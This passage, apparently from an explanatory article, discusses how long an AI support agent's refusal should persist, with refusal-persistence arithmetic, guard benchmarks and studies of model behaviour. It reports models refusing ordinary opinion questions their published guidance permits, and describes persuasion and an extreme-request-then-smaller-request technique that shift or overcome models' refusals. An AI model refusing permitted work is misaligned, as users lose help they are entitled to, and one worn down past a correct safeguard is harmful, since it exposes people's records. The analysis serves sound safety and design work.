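The standard errors are 5 to 8 points, so the three-point difference for Claude Haiku 4.5 in retail could easily be chance. A weaker model, Llama 3.1, gained much more on another benchmark, going from 0% to 76% in banking and to 85% in healthcare. In the four areas in the table, Llama 3.1 sometimes failed to follow the advice, and the direct version helped it more. Three other guards helped less than MENTOR, often because a blocked agent kept repeating the same call.

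A similar system for customer 4417 could respond to the blocked export with "First: verify the customer's identity" or "First: check for an approval". It could suggest such a step only if the rule contained one, so an agent under an absolute refusal would get no useful advice. In the game, the manager is part of the environment, so no choice of calls by the agent can guarantee an approval. Anand and colleagues also state that MENTOR acts only on tool calls and doesn't apply where the agent has to interact with people, so a support agent would need an extended version.

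The export rule restricts only the export, so the agent can still write helpful replies. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, the user either escalates or leaves. It recommends following a refusal with something constructive, such as acknowledging the user's position or suggesting a next step. The support agent could tell customer 4417 why it refused, what would lift the refusal and how long a review usually takes.

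### Why a refusal should survive repeated requests

The same arithmetic used to argue against permanent refusals also shows why companies want them. Suppose a refusal is correct, but the agent wrongly gives in to 1% of requests. If the refusal doesn't persist, a user who asks in each of 50 turns has a 39.5% chance of getting the records. If the first refusal stands for the rest of the session, the user gets only one real attempt and succeeds 1% of the time. If refusals expire after five turns, a patient user gets ten attempts.

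| How long a refusal lasts | Chance that a harmless user is wrongly blocked in turn 50 | Chance that a persistent user gets the records within 50 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Its own turn only | 1.0% | 39.5% |
| Five turns | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| Rest of the session | 39.5% | 1.0% |

Real attempts aren't independent, and simply repeating a request may be a weak attack. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, objecting or rephrasing got users less information than average. But Jordan cites a 2026 study by Nogueira and colleagues in which sustained persuasion after a refusal overcame models' safeguards.

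Jordan's main experiment shows how differently models treat a new request after refusing an earlier one. The user first made an extreme version of the request, asking the model to rank every institution of some kind, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagreed a fool. The user then asked for a single opinion. Claude Opus 5 answered 65.8% of these smaller requests, compared with 29.3% when users asked directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 1.7%, compared with 24.7% when users asked directly.

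Opus 5 had often partly answered the extreme request. When it had clearly refused, it answered the smaller one 42.3% of the time, still more often than when asked directly. Users had given it no new facts, so the earlier exchange alone made the difference. Jordan's results show that a company can't assume a refusal will affect later answers the same way in every model. They don't show that this technique can extract dangerous instructions, because no model became significantly more willing to help with requests for usable content.

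Developers try to shape such judgements through published guidance. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends its models to have, and the company uses it to train them. OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. According to Jordan, the August 2026 version, since revised, advises against topic-based refusals of opinion questions like these. GPT-5.6 Sol nevertheless answered only 58.8% of them when asked directly, and 43.3% after receiving the extreme version. Guidance can improve a model's decisions, but it doesn't give the operator a record of standing refusals or guarantee that a particular refusal will persist or end.

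The export rule can provide that guarantee, and the operator can choose how long a refusal lasts by deciding whether it is worse to send records wrongly or to withhold them wrongly. A company can't take back records it has sent to a stranger, but customer 4417 can usually wait a few hours, so it makes sense for the refusal to stay in place however many times the request is repeated and end only with an identity check or a manager's approval. If a delay could cause serious harm, as for the patient awaiting an operation, the company needs a reviewer who can respond at once.
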